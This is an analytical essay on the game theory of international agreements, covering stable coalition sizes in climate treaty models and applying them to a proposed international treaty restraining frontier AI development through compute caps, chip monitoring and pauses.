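A very effective middle option can even lead every state to join. Suppose gas cuts 0.8 units at a cost of 0.9 and solar costs 4.75. Solar is then worthwhile only when all twenty states are members. Each gets 15.25 and would get 15.2 by leaving, so all twenty stay. The agreement achieves all the gains from cooperation, which are 76 percent of the total benefit. Without gas, the stable coalition would have five members.

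Nearly all of that gain could come from gas alone. If all twenty states used only gas, they would gain 302 in total, compared with 305 if they also used solar. The last fifth of the cuts is expensive and adds almost nothing directly, but without it, a member could leave and the agreement's cuts would fall by only that member's 0.8 units. The inverse link still holds in a limited form, because the cuts that keep the coalition together are barely worthwhile to its members.

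### Are real cost curves like this?

There is good support for the example's feature that gas makes some cuts cheaper and others more expensive at the margin. With gas available, the last 0.6 units cost 9.17 each instead of 6. *On the Impact of Innovation on the Marginal Abatement Cost Curve* (Amir, Germain and Van Steenberghe, 2008) studied a firm that produces with capital and polluting energy. It proved that innovations which reduce emissions per unit of energy, such as replacing coal with gas, always lower marginal cost under lax emission limits and raise it under tight ones. Of the four kinds of innovation it considered, only cheaper end-of-pipe cleaning, such as scrubbers on a chimney, was sure to lower the whole curve. *Technical change and the marginal cost of abatement* (Baker, Clarke and Shittu, 2008) likewise found that the effect of technical change on marginal cost varies greatly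 with how economists model it.

Neither result shows that marginal cost is concave where a treaty requires it to be. A stepped curve is neither convex nor concave as a whole, and is concave only where a steep rise gives way to a flat stretch. Many small steps would approximate a smooth curve, so a large coalition requires a few big steps, with a wide cost gap between the cheap technology and the next one.

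Evidence on actual costs is mixed. Glenk et al. (2025), in *Constructing Carbon Abatement Cost Curves*, estimate that a carbon price of €85 per ton gives firms reason to cut about a third of their direct emissions, and that the incentive increases sharply above €100. If a small rise in price brings a lot of extra cuts, marginal cost must be fairly flat over those cuts. *Technology and learning in a global MAC curve* uses project data from the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals in 145 low-income countries, and finds that the average cost per unit first fell and then rose, for a convex curve overall. However, that curve combines projects in many countries, while the participation game needs the curve of a single state.

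Adding a fixed cost to the usual variable cost can also produce large stable agreements with large gains. Finus and Furini (2024) find some such cases in *Global Public Good Agreements with Fixed Costs*. But a fixed cost that a state can avoid by contributing nothing makes the cost function non-convex, so these cases relax more than the assumption about the shape of marginal cost.

The stepped curve is a natural shape for an industry with a few competing technologies. But a large agreement holds only if the steps closely match the number of states, and that condition is contrived.

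### Benefits that level off

When benefits level off, outsiders cut back as members do more, so the simple formula for the joiner's gain no longer applies. Karp and Simon state in Proposition 4 that even then, for any n up to N, some reduction in costs makes a coalition of at least n states stable. They prove this for the simultaneous version and report that the same reduction works in the leadership version.

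The proof uses a new marginal cost curve that almost eliminates the outsiders' response. The curve is low and nearly flat up to just below the amount that each member of a coalition of n − 1 states contributes, then rises almost vertically to rejoin the old curve. An outsider's contribution lies on the steep part, so it is almost as large as a member's and hardly changes when the nth state joins.

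For the nth state, matching the existing members is therefore almost free. All n members then increase their contributions together, and the newcomer gets n units for every unit it pays for. The coalition stops when the marginal cost of a unit equals n times its marginal benefit to one state, so every unit up to that point is worth more to the newcomer than it costs. (The appendix to the 2012 working paper at one point counts the outsiders as if they increased their contributions too, but the argument holds without that.)

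In an example with ten states, each has a cost of q²/2 and a benefit of 10Q − Q²/20, as in Barrett's 1994 model with γ = 1. When all states move simultaneously, no coalition is stable. To support a coalition of five, the construction makes marginal cost nearly flat at about 1.7 until a state contributes almost 8 units. If a fifth state joins, each member's contribution rises from 8 units to 8.6, while the outsiders stay just under 8. The newcomer's benefit rises by 5.3 and its cost by 4.7, so it joins.

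But states would also contribute nearly 8 units each if there were no treaty at all. The cost reduction makes the coalition stable and, at the same time, removes most of the reason for having one:

| Cost curve | Coalition it supports | Contribution per state with no treaty | Contribution per state under full cooperation | Gains from cooperation, as a share of the fully cooperative payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
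| q²/2 | None | 5 | 9.1 | 20% |
| Reduced to support five | 5 | 8 | 9.1 | 1.4% |
| Reduced to support ten | 10 | 9 | 9.1 | 0.01% |

Diamantoudi and colleagues later found the same pattern with cheap abatement. Proposition 4 refutes the small-size result for concave benefits, but its construction is consistent with the inverse link. The proposition itself doesn't cover the gains. Karp and Simon also don't show how to get a coalition of exactly n instead of at least n.

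The small gains come from the construction, and concave benefits don't always imply them. In the example where all twenty states adopt solar, suppose the benefit levels off slightly, to Q − Q²/4000, so that the value of a unit falls from 1 at the start to 0.99 when total cuts reach 20. A member then gets 15.15 by staying and would get 15.14 by leaving, so all twenty stay, and the gains from cooperation are still about three-quarters of the total benefit. Even gas costs outsiders more than it is worth to them, so they have no contributions to cut back and don't undermine the agreement. But the margin between staying and leaving is very thin, and slightly more curvature would break the agreement.

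### Could anyone bring such costs about?

Karp's later case for optimism, made with Sakamoto, assumes a standard abatement technology instead of the cost functions that he and Simon thought might be hard to design. In their model, large agreements come from repeated negotiation, in which states abandon weak treaties because they believe a better one is possible but hard to reach.

A government can fund research but has little control over which part of the cost curve the research will lower. In the example with gas at 0.5, a programme that reduced the cost of solar from 6.6 to 6.45 would end the agreement among eleven states and leave only the coalition of two.

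## 2019 to 2025: large stable coalitions that achieve little

Michael Rauscher, an economist at the University of Rostock, wrote the main reply to Karp and Simon in 2019. He accepts that concave marginal cost allows stable coalitions of any size. But he objects that the flat cost curves that make large coalitions stable also make full cooperation much more ambitious, so a coalition of only some states achieves almost nothing by comparison.

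### A cost curve that allows 23 members

Each unit that any state contributes is again worth 1 to every state. Rauscher's cost function is

C(q) = q + γq^(1+α)/(1+α)

so marginal cost is 1 + γq^α. (Here γ only scales the cost and has nothing to do with Barrett's ratio.) Marginal cost is concave when α is below 1, and the curve flattens more sharply the smaller α is. Even the first unit costs a state as much as it is worth to that state, so outsiders contribute nothing.

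A coalition of n contributes until marginal cost equals n. Each member then contributes

sₙ = ((n − 1)/γ)^(1/α)

After costs, a member's payoff is (n − 1)sₙ × α/(1 + α). If the nth state had stayed out, it would have received (n − 1)sₙ₋₁ from the other members at no cost. It therefore joins if

sₙ/sₙ₋₁ = ((n − 1)/(n − 2))^(1/α) ≥ 1 + 1/α

Solving this for the number of existing members shows that a coalition keeps attracting states as long as it is smaller than

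1/(1 − (α/(1 + α))^α)

The size of the stable coalition is this number rounded up. (Rauscher calls it the critical size, but it isn't the same as the critical size in the leadership version.) Neither γ nor N appears in the formula, so the general level of costs and the number of states don't affect how many states join, as long as there are enough states.

With a hundred states, the formulas give these results:

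| α | Formula before rounding | Stable coalition | Last member multiplies the others' contributions by | Gains from cooperation, as a share of total benefit | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 (by the tie rule) | 2 | 50% | 1 in 830 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 | 4 | 33% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 4 | 7.6 | 17% | 1 in 170 million |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 5 | 18 | 9% | 1 in 160 trillion |
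| 0.01 | 22.2 | 23 | 105 | 1% | 1 in 10⁶⁴ |

(Rauscher gives 130 instead of 105 for the last row, but his own formula, (22/21)¹⁰⁰, comes to about 105. A few other entries in his table contain similar slips, none of which changes his conclusion.)

### Why each newcomer must multiply everyone's effort

A member's own costs use up all but a fraction α/(1 + α) of what its partners contribute, whereas an outsider keeps the full amount. When α is 0.01, that fraction is 1/101, and the cost curve is so flat that nearly every unit costs a member almost as much as it is worth to the whole coalition.

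The 23rd state therefore chooses between the full benefit of what 22 members contribute without it and 1/101 of the benefit of what they would contribute with it. It joins only if its arrival makes each of them contribute at least 101 times as much. They would contribute 105 times as much, so it joins. A 24th state would make each member contribute only 85 times as much, so it stays out.

Full cooperation would still include that 85-fold increase, then a 70-fold increase for the 25th state, and so on up to the hundredth. Each of the 23 members contributes about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶ of what it would if all hundred states cooperated.

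If the world had 23 states, all of them would join the coalition and achieve the full gains from cooperation. With a 24th state, the coalition would still have 23 members, each contributing as much as before, but it would achieve only 6 percent of the full gains. The share would fall because full cooperation would now require each state to contribute 85 times as much.

The power formula makes these numbers extreme, but Rauscher finds the same pattern in cost curves made of straight pieces. Suppose marginal cost is a straight line for coalitions of up to three, then bends just enough for each further state to break even by joining. If each member contributes 1 unit in a coalition of two, it contributes 2 in a coalition of three, 6 in a coalition of four, 30 in a coalition of five and about 5.5 million in a coalition of ten. The factor by which each member's contribution grows when the nth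 state joins approaches 2n − 4.

These factors compound because every coalition along the way has to attract the next state. Karp and Simon's kink needs only one large jump, so their coalition of ten still achieves 10 percent of the gains, but seven outsiders have to join at once. On curves like these, a partial coalition that grows gradually achieves almost nothing, although gradual growth is easier to imagine diplomatically.

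### A curve that turns upwards at the right point

Rauscher considers a marginal cost curve that stops flattening at the stable coalition's level of contribution and continues from there as a straight line. Full cooperation among a hundred states would still require each state to contribute 239 times as much as a member of the coalition of five when α is 0.1, and 351 times as much as a member of the coalition of 23 when α is 0.01.

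The coalition achieves much only if the curve is S-shaped, flattening up to the amount the members contribute and then rising ever more steeply. If the curve starts to steepen before that point, the coalition is small, and if it starts later, the coalition is large but achieves little.

Rauscher thinks an S-shaped curve could be realistic. Investment in cutting emissions could bring nearly constant returns up to some level and much worse returns after that. He also cites a well-known global cost curve from the consulting firm McKinsey, on which costs rise almost in a straight line before turning convex for ambitious targets. But he finds it unrealistic that the turn would come exactly where the stable coalition needs it.

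His own model already contains an extreme version of such a turn. He measures a state's contribution as the share of its emissions that it cuts. This share cannot exceed 1, and he keeps it within that limit by assuming that γ is at least N − 1. For a hundred states, γ must be at least 99, so no coalition short of full membership reaches the limit.

If γ is 22 instead, with α still at 0.01, the 23 members cut all their emissions and achieve 23 percent of the gains from cooperation. The share drops to about 2 percent if γ is 22.5, and to 0.3 percent if γ is 23. The extremely small shares therefore come from the assumption about γ. But the steep drop supports Rauscher's doubts, since even a slight mismatch loses most of the potential gains.

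The coincidence is more plausible when states choose between a few technologies, as in the coal, gas and solar example. A coalition that finds solar worthwhile switches to it completely, so its members' contributions reach the limit without fine-tuning. But whether enough states join still depends on rounding.

### Do larger coalitions go with smaller gains?

Karp and Sakamoto had already studied power-function costs in the 2018 draft of a paper that appeared in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2021. They note that economists sometimes take the constant-cost model to show that states cooperate least where cooperation is most valuable, and they call such assertions "in general, unwarranted". As the cost exponent falls and the coalition grows, the gains from cooperation can rise or fall.

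In the following example, fifteen states have marginal cost q^k, and each unit contributed is worth either 1 or 0.05 to every state. This value does not affect how many states join.

| Exponent k | Stable coalition | Gains per state if a unit is worth 1 | Gains per state if a unit is worth 0.05 | Gains as a share of total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.21 | 30% |
| 2 | 2 | 24 | 0.27 | 41% |
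| 1 | 3 | 98 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 786 billion | 0.004 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 15 | 6 × 10¹¹⁶ | almost 0 | 1% |

If a unit is worth 1, the gains grow with the coalition, but if it is worth 0.05, they first rise and then fall. This is because all these marginal cost curves cross at a contribution of exactly one unit. A low exponent reduces the marginal cost of contributions above that point and raises it below. Whether absolute gains rise or fall therefore depends on whether states contribute more or less than that arbitrary amount.

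Measuring the gains as a share of the total benefit under full cooperation avoids this problem, because the value of a unit cancels out. This share also rises and then falls, so Karp and Sakamoto are right that it doesn't move in one direction. But most of the rise happens while the coalition stays at two members. Once the exponent drops below 1 and coalitions begin to grow, the share falls from 44 percent to 1 percent, roughly as the inverse link implies.

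Karp and Sakamoto's larger challenge is to the one-shot game itself. In their model, states meet every period, and any of them can end the current treaty, after which a new coalition forms at random from among the stable ones. Members abandon a small coalition at the first opportunity, because next time they may be outsiders. They keep a large one, because if one member left, the rest would dissolve the treaty and start again. With fifteen states and quadratic costs, the one-shot game allows only three members. In the repeated game, the outcome depends on how much weight a state gives to the next period's payoff compared with today's. With a weight below 0.588, coalitions of three keep forming and dissolving. At 0.7, a lasting coalition can have five, six or seven members, and above 0.861 it can include all fifteen. For a coalition of seven to last at 0.7, states must believe that each new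 round of talks has an 11 percent chance of producing one. If the chance were noticeably higher, members would leave in the hope of free-riding on the next large coalition, and if it were lower, they would settle for a weaker treaty. In the constant-cost model, repeated negotiation reverses the inverse link, because a larger benefit per unit lowers the patience needed to sustain a treaty among all states. Kováč and Schmidt (2019) also get large coalitions from several rounds of negotiation, because a single departure would delay agreement for everyone.

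### The same pattern with constant marginal cost

Accinelli, Afsar and colleagues (2025) found in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation in the case of quasi‐linear utilities* that large coalitions can achieve little even when the model doesn't use concave marginal cost. They extend an earlier model by Baliga and Maskin. Each state receives a benefit of r^α, where r is the total contribution, and pays 1 for every unit it contributes itself. The exponent α now describes benefits instead of costs. It lies between 0 and 1, so benefits grow more slowly as r rises, but they grow almost in proportion to r when α is close to 1.

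A coalition of n contributes until one more unit is worth exactly 1 to its members together:

n × αr^(α−1) = 1

Multiplying both sides by r shows that the members' total cost equals nαr^α. Each member's cost is therefore a fraction α of its benefit, which leaves it a net benefit of (1 − α)r^α. With two or more members, the coalition already contributes more than any outsider would contribute alone, so outsiders contribute nothing and receive the full benefit r^α.

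Solving the same equation for r shows that each state's benefit is proportional to n^(α/(1−α)). The nth state joins if its smaller fraction of the new benefit is worth at least as much as the whole of the old one:

(n/(n − 1))^(α/(1−α)) × (1 − α) ≥ 1

This is Rauscher's condition with α/(1 − α) in place of his 1/α and one member fewer. Rauscher's model has the curvature in the costs, while this one has it in the benefits. In both, a larger coalition forms only when counting one more state's benefit leads the members to contribute many times more. The trade-off Rauscher found is therefore not specific to his cost function.

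With ten states, the results are:

| α | Stable coalition | Total payoff under full cooperation, as a multiple of the payoff with no treaty | Gains from cooperation, as a share of total benefit | Share of gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (by the tie rule) | 5 | 40% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 110 million | 10% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 6 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 5% | 0.05% |
| 0.97 | 9 | 7 × 10³⁰ | 3% | 14% |
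| 0.975 | 10 | 3 × 10³⁷ | 2.5% | 100% |

Accinelli and colleagues prove that as α rises, stable coalitions grow from one member to all N, and full cooperation becomes more valuable compared with no treaty. The share of gains achieved first falls sharply and then recovers. They place the low point at roughly N/e members, where e is about 2.72, which is 37 states out of a hundred, though with ten states it comes at about five.

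The recovery comes late. In a world of ten states, a coalition of nine still misses 86 percent of the gains when α is 0.97, because the tenth state's benefit would have greatly raised the members' contributions.

Members also do worse relative to outsiders as α rises. A member's payoff is half of an outsider's at α = 0.5 and only 3 percent at α = 0.97. Accinelli and colleagues see this as a practical obstacle, since it is hard to persuade a state to take the worse position even if leaving would make it worse off still.

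A follow-up paper, *Stable coalition formation through bargaining for the preservation of public goods* (Accinelli, Afsar and colleagues, 2025), lets states value the good differently. The states that value it most then form the coalition, and differences between states tend to make the coalition smaller. Large coalitions can still achieve little, with two exceptions. A coalition does well if the outsiders hardly care about the good, because including them would add little. It also does well if every state joins, which always happens when α is high enough.

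### Large gains by which measure?

As coalitions grow in these results, the gains from cooperation shrink as a share of the total benefit, from 40 percent to 2.5 percent in the example with ten states. States that cooperate fully at α = 0.975 spend 97.5 percent of the benefit on producing it. The results seem to contradict the inverse link only if full cooperation is compared with no treaty, because by that measure it becomes ever more valuable as coalitions grow.

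The two measures give different results because states would achieve almost none of the possible payoff without a treaty, but costs use up nearly all of the benefit when there is a treaty. The gains are therefore small in the same sense as in the constant-cost model, as they are with Rauscher's cost curve and in Karp and Sakamoto's example when the exponent is low. All three formulas produce large coalitions by making further contributions barely worthwhile to the members.

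Because these large coalitions achieve little, they are only limited evidence against the inverse link between coalition size and gains. Karp and Simon's specially designed cost reductions, which combine full membership with large gains, are better counterexamples.

### Separate tests for size and achievement

A state decides whether to join by comparing the coalition with and without it as a member. In Rauscher's model, as in every case where outsiders don't respond to the coalition, the result doesn't depend on how many other states remain outside. But the share of gains achieved depends heavily on that number, because it determines how far the stable coalition is from full cooperation. A stable coalition of 23 members can therefore achieve all the gains in a world of 23 states and practically none in a world of a hundred.

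A proof about the size of stable coalitions therefore can't settle how much they achieve, or the reverse. Rauscher's result doesn't support the claim that stable coalitions have only two or three members, since his formula allows 23. Karp and Simon's proof that large coalitions exist doesn't refute Rauscher's result unless it comes with a calculation of what those coalitions achieve. Small coalitions can achieve more than large ones. In Accinelli and colleagues' model with ten states, two members achieve 21 percent of the gains at α = 0.5, while six achieve 0.05 percent at α = 0.95.

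A coalition that achieves a small share of the possible gains can also raise payoffs greatly. At α = 0.9, the coalition of four achieves only 0.2 percent of the gains, but it raises total payoff from 3.5 to about 650,000. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether one compares it with full cooperation or with no treaty. Accinelli and colleagues make both comparisons, and draw a pessimistic conclusion from the first and an optimistic one from the second.

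Membership is much easier to observe than achievement. Rauscher mentions the 2015 Paris Agreement, which nearly every country joined but whose members have made only partial efforts. In his model, members do whatever is best for them jointly, so it doesn't explain this case. He says game theorists still lack a model that explains it.

Some models do combine large coalitions with large gains, as Finus and Furini's agreements with fixed costs sometimes do. In *Governance on Multiple Global Public Goods*, Finus and Furini (2026) find other examples in which states provide two public goods and having more of one makes the other sufficiently more valuable. Outsiders may then respond to a coalition's efforts by contributing more themselves. But if the two goods are substitutes, a growing coalition can reduce the supply of one of them, and in some cases total payoff is lowest when every state has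 joined.

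## Which cost and benefit shapes fit restraint of frontier AI

A ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so economists can measure contributions to a climate treaty in tons. Restraint of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time, has no such unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to AI far smarter than humans. The treaty measures restraint by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

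The number of operations needed to train a model to a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued for three years, a fixed cap on training operations would allow models as capable as those that take 27 times the cap to train today. A state that keeps to a fixed cap therefore contributes less restraint over time. Time is a better unit for the treaty models, with each month that a state delays building more capable systems counting as one unit of restraint.

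The state that holds back bears most of the cost. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits of better AI, losses for the state's industry and financial markets, possible leaks of secrets through inspections and, for the United States, the loss of its technological lead.

Other states gain a lower risk of catastrophe, which could be worth a great deal. In an article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), the economist Charles Jones uses US regulators' value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head.

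Losing a lead in AI differs from the other costs of restraint because rivals gain what the state loses. In the climate models, a state outside the coalition gains only from a better climate, but in AI it may also get ahead of the states that hold back. The cost of restraint can therefore depend on what other states do.

### Costs that rise smoothly

A government could start by requiring tests, then slow training, and finally halt it. If each measure costs more than the last, the cost of restraint is convex, as it is in the treaty models. There are two reasons to think marginal cost is convex too.

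The proposed treaty would require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) to be in a monitored facility. Large clusters are the most dangerous and the easiest to find. A developer could reach the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours with 100,000 H100s, but would need two years with 16. Satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 chips, and Scher and colleagues expect governments to register those on the first day. They allow 100 days for clusters of 100 chips and two years for clusters of 16. Finding the smallest clusters may require sting operations and monitoring of the black market. Enforcement can therefore cover most of the world's AI chips at little cost, but extending it to the few that remain is expensive.

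Progress in algorithms would make this worse. If training kept getting three times more efficient each year, inspectors would have to monitor clusters of fewer than two chips after two years, and eventually home computers. To prevent this, Scher and colleagues propose restricting AI research as well, which they admit is normally a bad idea.

The other argument concerns lost growth. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares pausing AI today to pausing electricity in 1880, and argues that a halt becomes more expensive as AI accounts for more of economic growth. Suppose AI would add one percentage point to growth in the first year, two in the second, and so on. If a state paused, its output would be about 1 percent lower than it would otherwise have been in the first year, 3 percent lower in the second, 6 in the third, 10 in the fourth and 15 in the fifth. Each further year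 of pause would cost more than the last, by a growing amount.

A different way of counting reverses this result. Suppose a pause only postpones the benefits of AI, and a state discounts future benefits by 5 percent a year. The first year of pause costs the state 4.8 percent of AI's total value to it, and the tenth costs 3.1 percent. Marginal cost therefore falls as the pause lengthens, which the treaty models rule out. This calculation counts the whole future, but a government facing an election would probably care more about the earlier one, which counts only what a state misses while the pause lasts.

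### A cheap stage and a costly halt

Restraint might instead come in a few large steps. Scher and colleagues outline six stages, beginning with the United States and China. In the first, the two countries make a joint declaration and start tracking chips. In the second, they exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used. Up to this point, companies can keep training much as before.

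In the fourth stage, the cap on training, the monitoring of chips and the research restrictions take effect. The cap is low enough to stop frontier training outright. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the cap allows. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely.

After that step, lowering the cap to 10²³ could cost frontier developers little more, since they would already have stopped their large training runs and could still earn money by running existing models. The blog post *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) assumes that a pause would cut spending on AI training by 90 percent at the start, which leaves only a tenth to cut later. Marginal cost that rises steeply and then flattens also sustained the large solar agreement in Karp and Simon's example.

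But the large step may come more from the treaty's design than from the costs themselves. Negotiators could start with a cap of 10²⁶ and lower it gradually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, instead imagines governments gradually raising a cap as AI becomes safer to develop. Scher and colleagues also call their stages a hypothetical scenario and don't estimate what any stage would cost.

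The flat stretch is also more plausible if restraint is measured by the level of the cap than by the length of the halt. The halt could last for decades, and each year could cost more than the last if AI would otherwise have driven growth. The case for a flat stretch is therefore weak if restraint is measured in months of delay.

### What a pause would cost a state

No available estimate determines the curvature of marginal cost. Measuring it would require cost estimates for at least three nonzero levels of restraint, because detecting curvature takes at least three marginal costs.

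*Financial costs of an AI pause* compares a single pause to having no regulation. It predicts interest rates of about 7 percent in 2029 with the pause and 11 percent without it, assuming investors would otherwise expect economic growth to climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares a halt to the Second World War, which at its peak cost the United States over 40 percent of its yearly output. The essay predicts that a halt would cost far less but gives no figure.

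Guthmann (2026) asked in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?* how much of AI's benefit a pause would lose per unit of time, which is the marginal cost of restraint. Guthmann had not seen a great analysis of the question, so any cost curve in a model of AI restraint is an assumption for now.

### One unrestrained developer

Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who builds superintelligence, anywhere, threatens everyone. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would last until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later. Only a halt by every capable state could last as long as necessary, so most of the benefit comes when the last of them joins.

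Restraint of frontier AI differs from the climate thresholds in Barrett's model, where one state can make up for another's shortfall. No amount of American restraint offsets a developer elsewhere that keeps building frontier AI. Economists call this a weakest-link problem because the result depends on whoever contributes least.

The possibility that an outsider catches up also affects the rules for leaving an agreement. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training compute, and that a state outside the agreement then buys enough chips to match it. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so Finke recommends letting members withdraw at four months' notice. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

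Scher and colleagues respond to the same danger by making it harder to leave. A departing state would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. It would still face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military attack if it tried to build superintelligence. These penalties would also apply to states that never joined, so staying outside would no longer be as comfortable as it is in the participation game.

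Finke also asks how an agreement should end once it has served its purpose. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys, including the main nuclear arms treaties and the Paris Agreement, sets conditions for this. Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. With a fixed end date, however, developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing to speed up, which would make restraint in those months worth less than in earlier ones.

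The weakest-link view is less secure than it looks. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers the most explicit model of how restraint lowers risk. A leading state is six months ahead of a follower, and the danger that each creates per month is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. h(F) is the danger of having systems of that capability in use. k(F) × speed is the danger of building more capable ones, which grows with the pace of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both dangers to 36 percent of their previous level.

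A pause removes the danger from building new systems, while continued safety research reduces the danger from existing ones. Adding up λ over time gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan's example gives these results for pauses with continued safety research:

| Who pauses | Length of pause | Global probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 80% |
| Leader only | 12 months | 29% |
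| Both states | 12 months | 27% |
| Both states | 24 months | 6.7% |
| Both states | 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both states | 48 months | 1.5% |

The benefit of a pause levels off smoothly here, with each further year removing less risk than the one before. Having the follower join a 12-month pause adds only two percentage points to that benefit, partly because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader and so slows down when the leader stops.

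These figures assume that the first state to reach F = 1 ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to protect the world. If the follower stays dangerous until it also reaches F = 1, the leader's 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. If the follower also did safety research as productively as the leader, the risk would fall much further, to 62 percent. Whether restraint is a weakest-link problem therefore depends on whether the first state to reach F = 1 can protect everyone from the states behind it.

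Even if a dangerous level of capability exists, nobody knows what scale of training would reach it, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Uncertainty about this threshold gives each state much less reason to do its full share.

Restraint can also raise risk if it starts too late. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer's chips keep accumulating while it pauses, so it passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster once it resumes. In the paper's example, this happens when the pause starts after month 12.8. A benefit function such as B(Q), which depends only on total restraint, leaves out this effect of timing.

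### Restraint that costs less when rivals hold back

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use four payoff matrices to describe the choice between racing and holding back for two identical states. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every mental task.) They start with the payoffs assumed by those who favour racing, then revise them as their argument proceeds.

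| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best reply if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the view of those who favour racing) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Race |
| A race brings serious catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Race |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Either |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Hold back |

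Only the order of the numbers matters. The first two matrices are prisoners' dilemmas. The last is a stag hunt, in which each state wants to hold back if the other does. This makes it a coordination game, like Barrett's treaties with increasing returns.

The change to a stag hunt depends on the last assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff from mutual restraint because states could work together on safety and would be less likely to go to war. Without that increase, a state whose rival holds back is indifferent between racing and holding back. If the rival races, racing is the better reply in all four matrices, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race.

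Some developers say their own restraint depends on others. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace, but they worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. These statements are weak evidence about states, because a company gives up nothing by saying it would slow down if its competitors did.

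Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work out when two powers with an agreement would both keep to it. They study chips with built-in security processors that could prove how their owners use them. Each power gets 1 if both comply, V if it wins a race, and 0 if it loses or a catastrophe happens. If p is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and s is the chance that the first to cheat wins, neither power wants to cheat when

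V × (1 − p) × s < 1

With V at 1.5 and p at 10 percent, cheating doesn't pay unless the cheater's chance of winning is above 74 percent. Quick detection could keep it below that. If V is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, not much better than even odds. When p is above 1 − 1/V, or one in three for V = 1.5, cheating doesn't pay even for a power that is sure to beat its rival. (Aarne and Petrie give this limit as 1/V, which doesn't follow from their own inequality.)

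The same race can therefore be a prisoners' dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on quantities that nobody has measured. Aarne and Petrie also note that assuming defeat is as bad as catastrophe can make cheating look less tempting than it is. A state that would rather lose to a rival than face a catastrophe has less to fear from starting a race.

### Gan's agreement between two states

Gan's paper also contains a game in which the leader and the follower each choose whether to pause or advance. Surviving is worth 1 to each state. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the states share equally unless one advances alone and gets all of it. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. If both pause, for example, each state's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

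| A state's choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma. A state that pauses gives up 0.7 if its rival also pauses and 0.4 if its rival advances. The loss is larger when the rival pauses because a secret advance would then win full control. The rivalry argument is based on the opposite assumption, that the loss is larger when the rival advances.

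Monitoring can change that. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. If they do so in time, the other state resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. The time available for a response is the window, w. The chance of escaping detection for that long is e^(−mw), so a state complies if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

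This requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Each state also has to pay 27m for the monitoring, and it will agree only if this is no more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. In general, cooperation is possible if, for both states,

ln[(T − R)/(P − R)] / w ≤ m ≤ (P − R)/η

where P is the payoff when both pause, T the payoff from an undetected advance, R the payoff when both race, and η the price of monitoring. With Gan's numbers, the window has to be at least 6.89 months. If it is, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses, and the dilemma becomes a coordination game. Both states racing remains an equilibrium.

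The follower's window for a secret advance is the time it would need to catch up with the paused leader. This window starts at 12 months but shrinks during the pause, because both states keep adding chips and a secret programme could use them all.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time, in months | Cost of enough monitoring, per state | Payoff from the pause after that cost (racing gives 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
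| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
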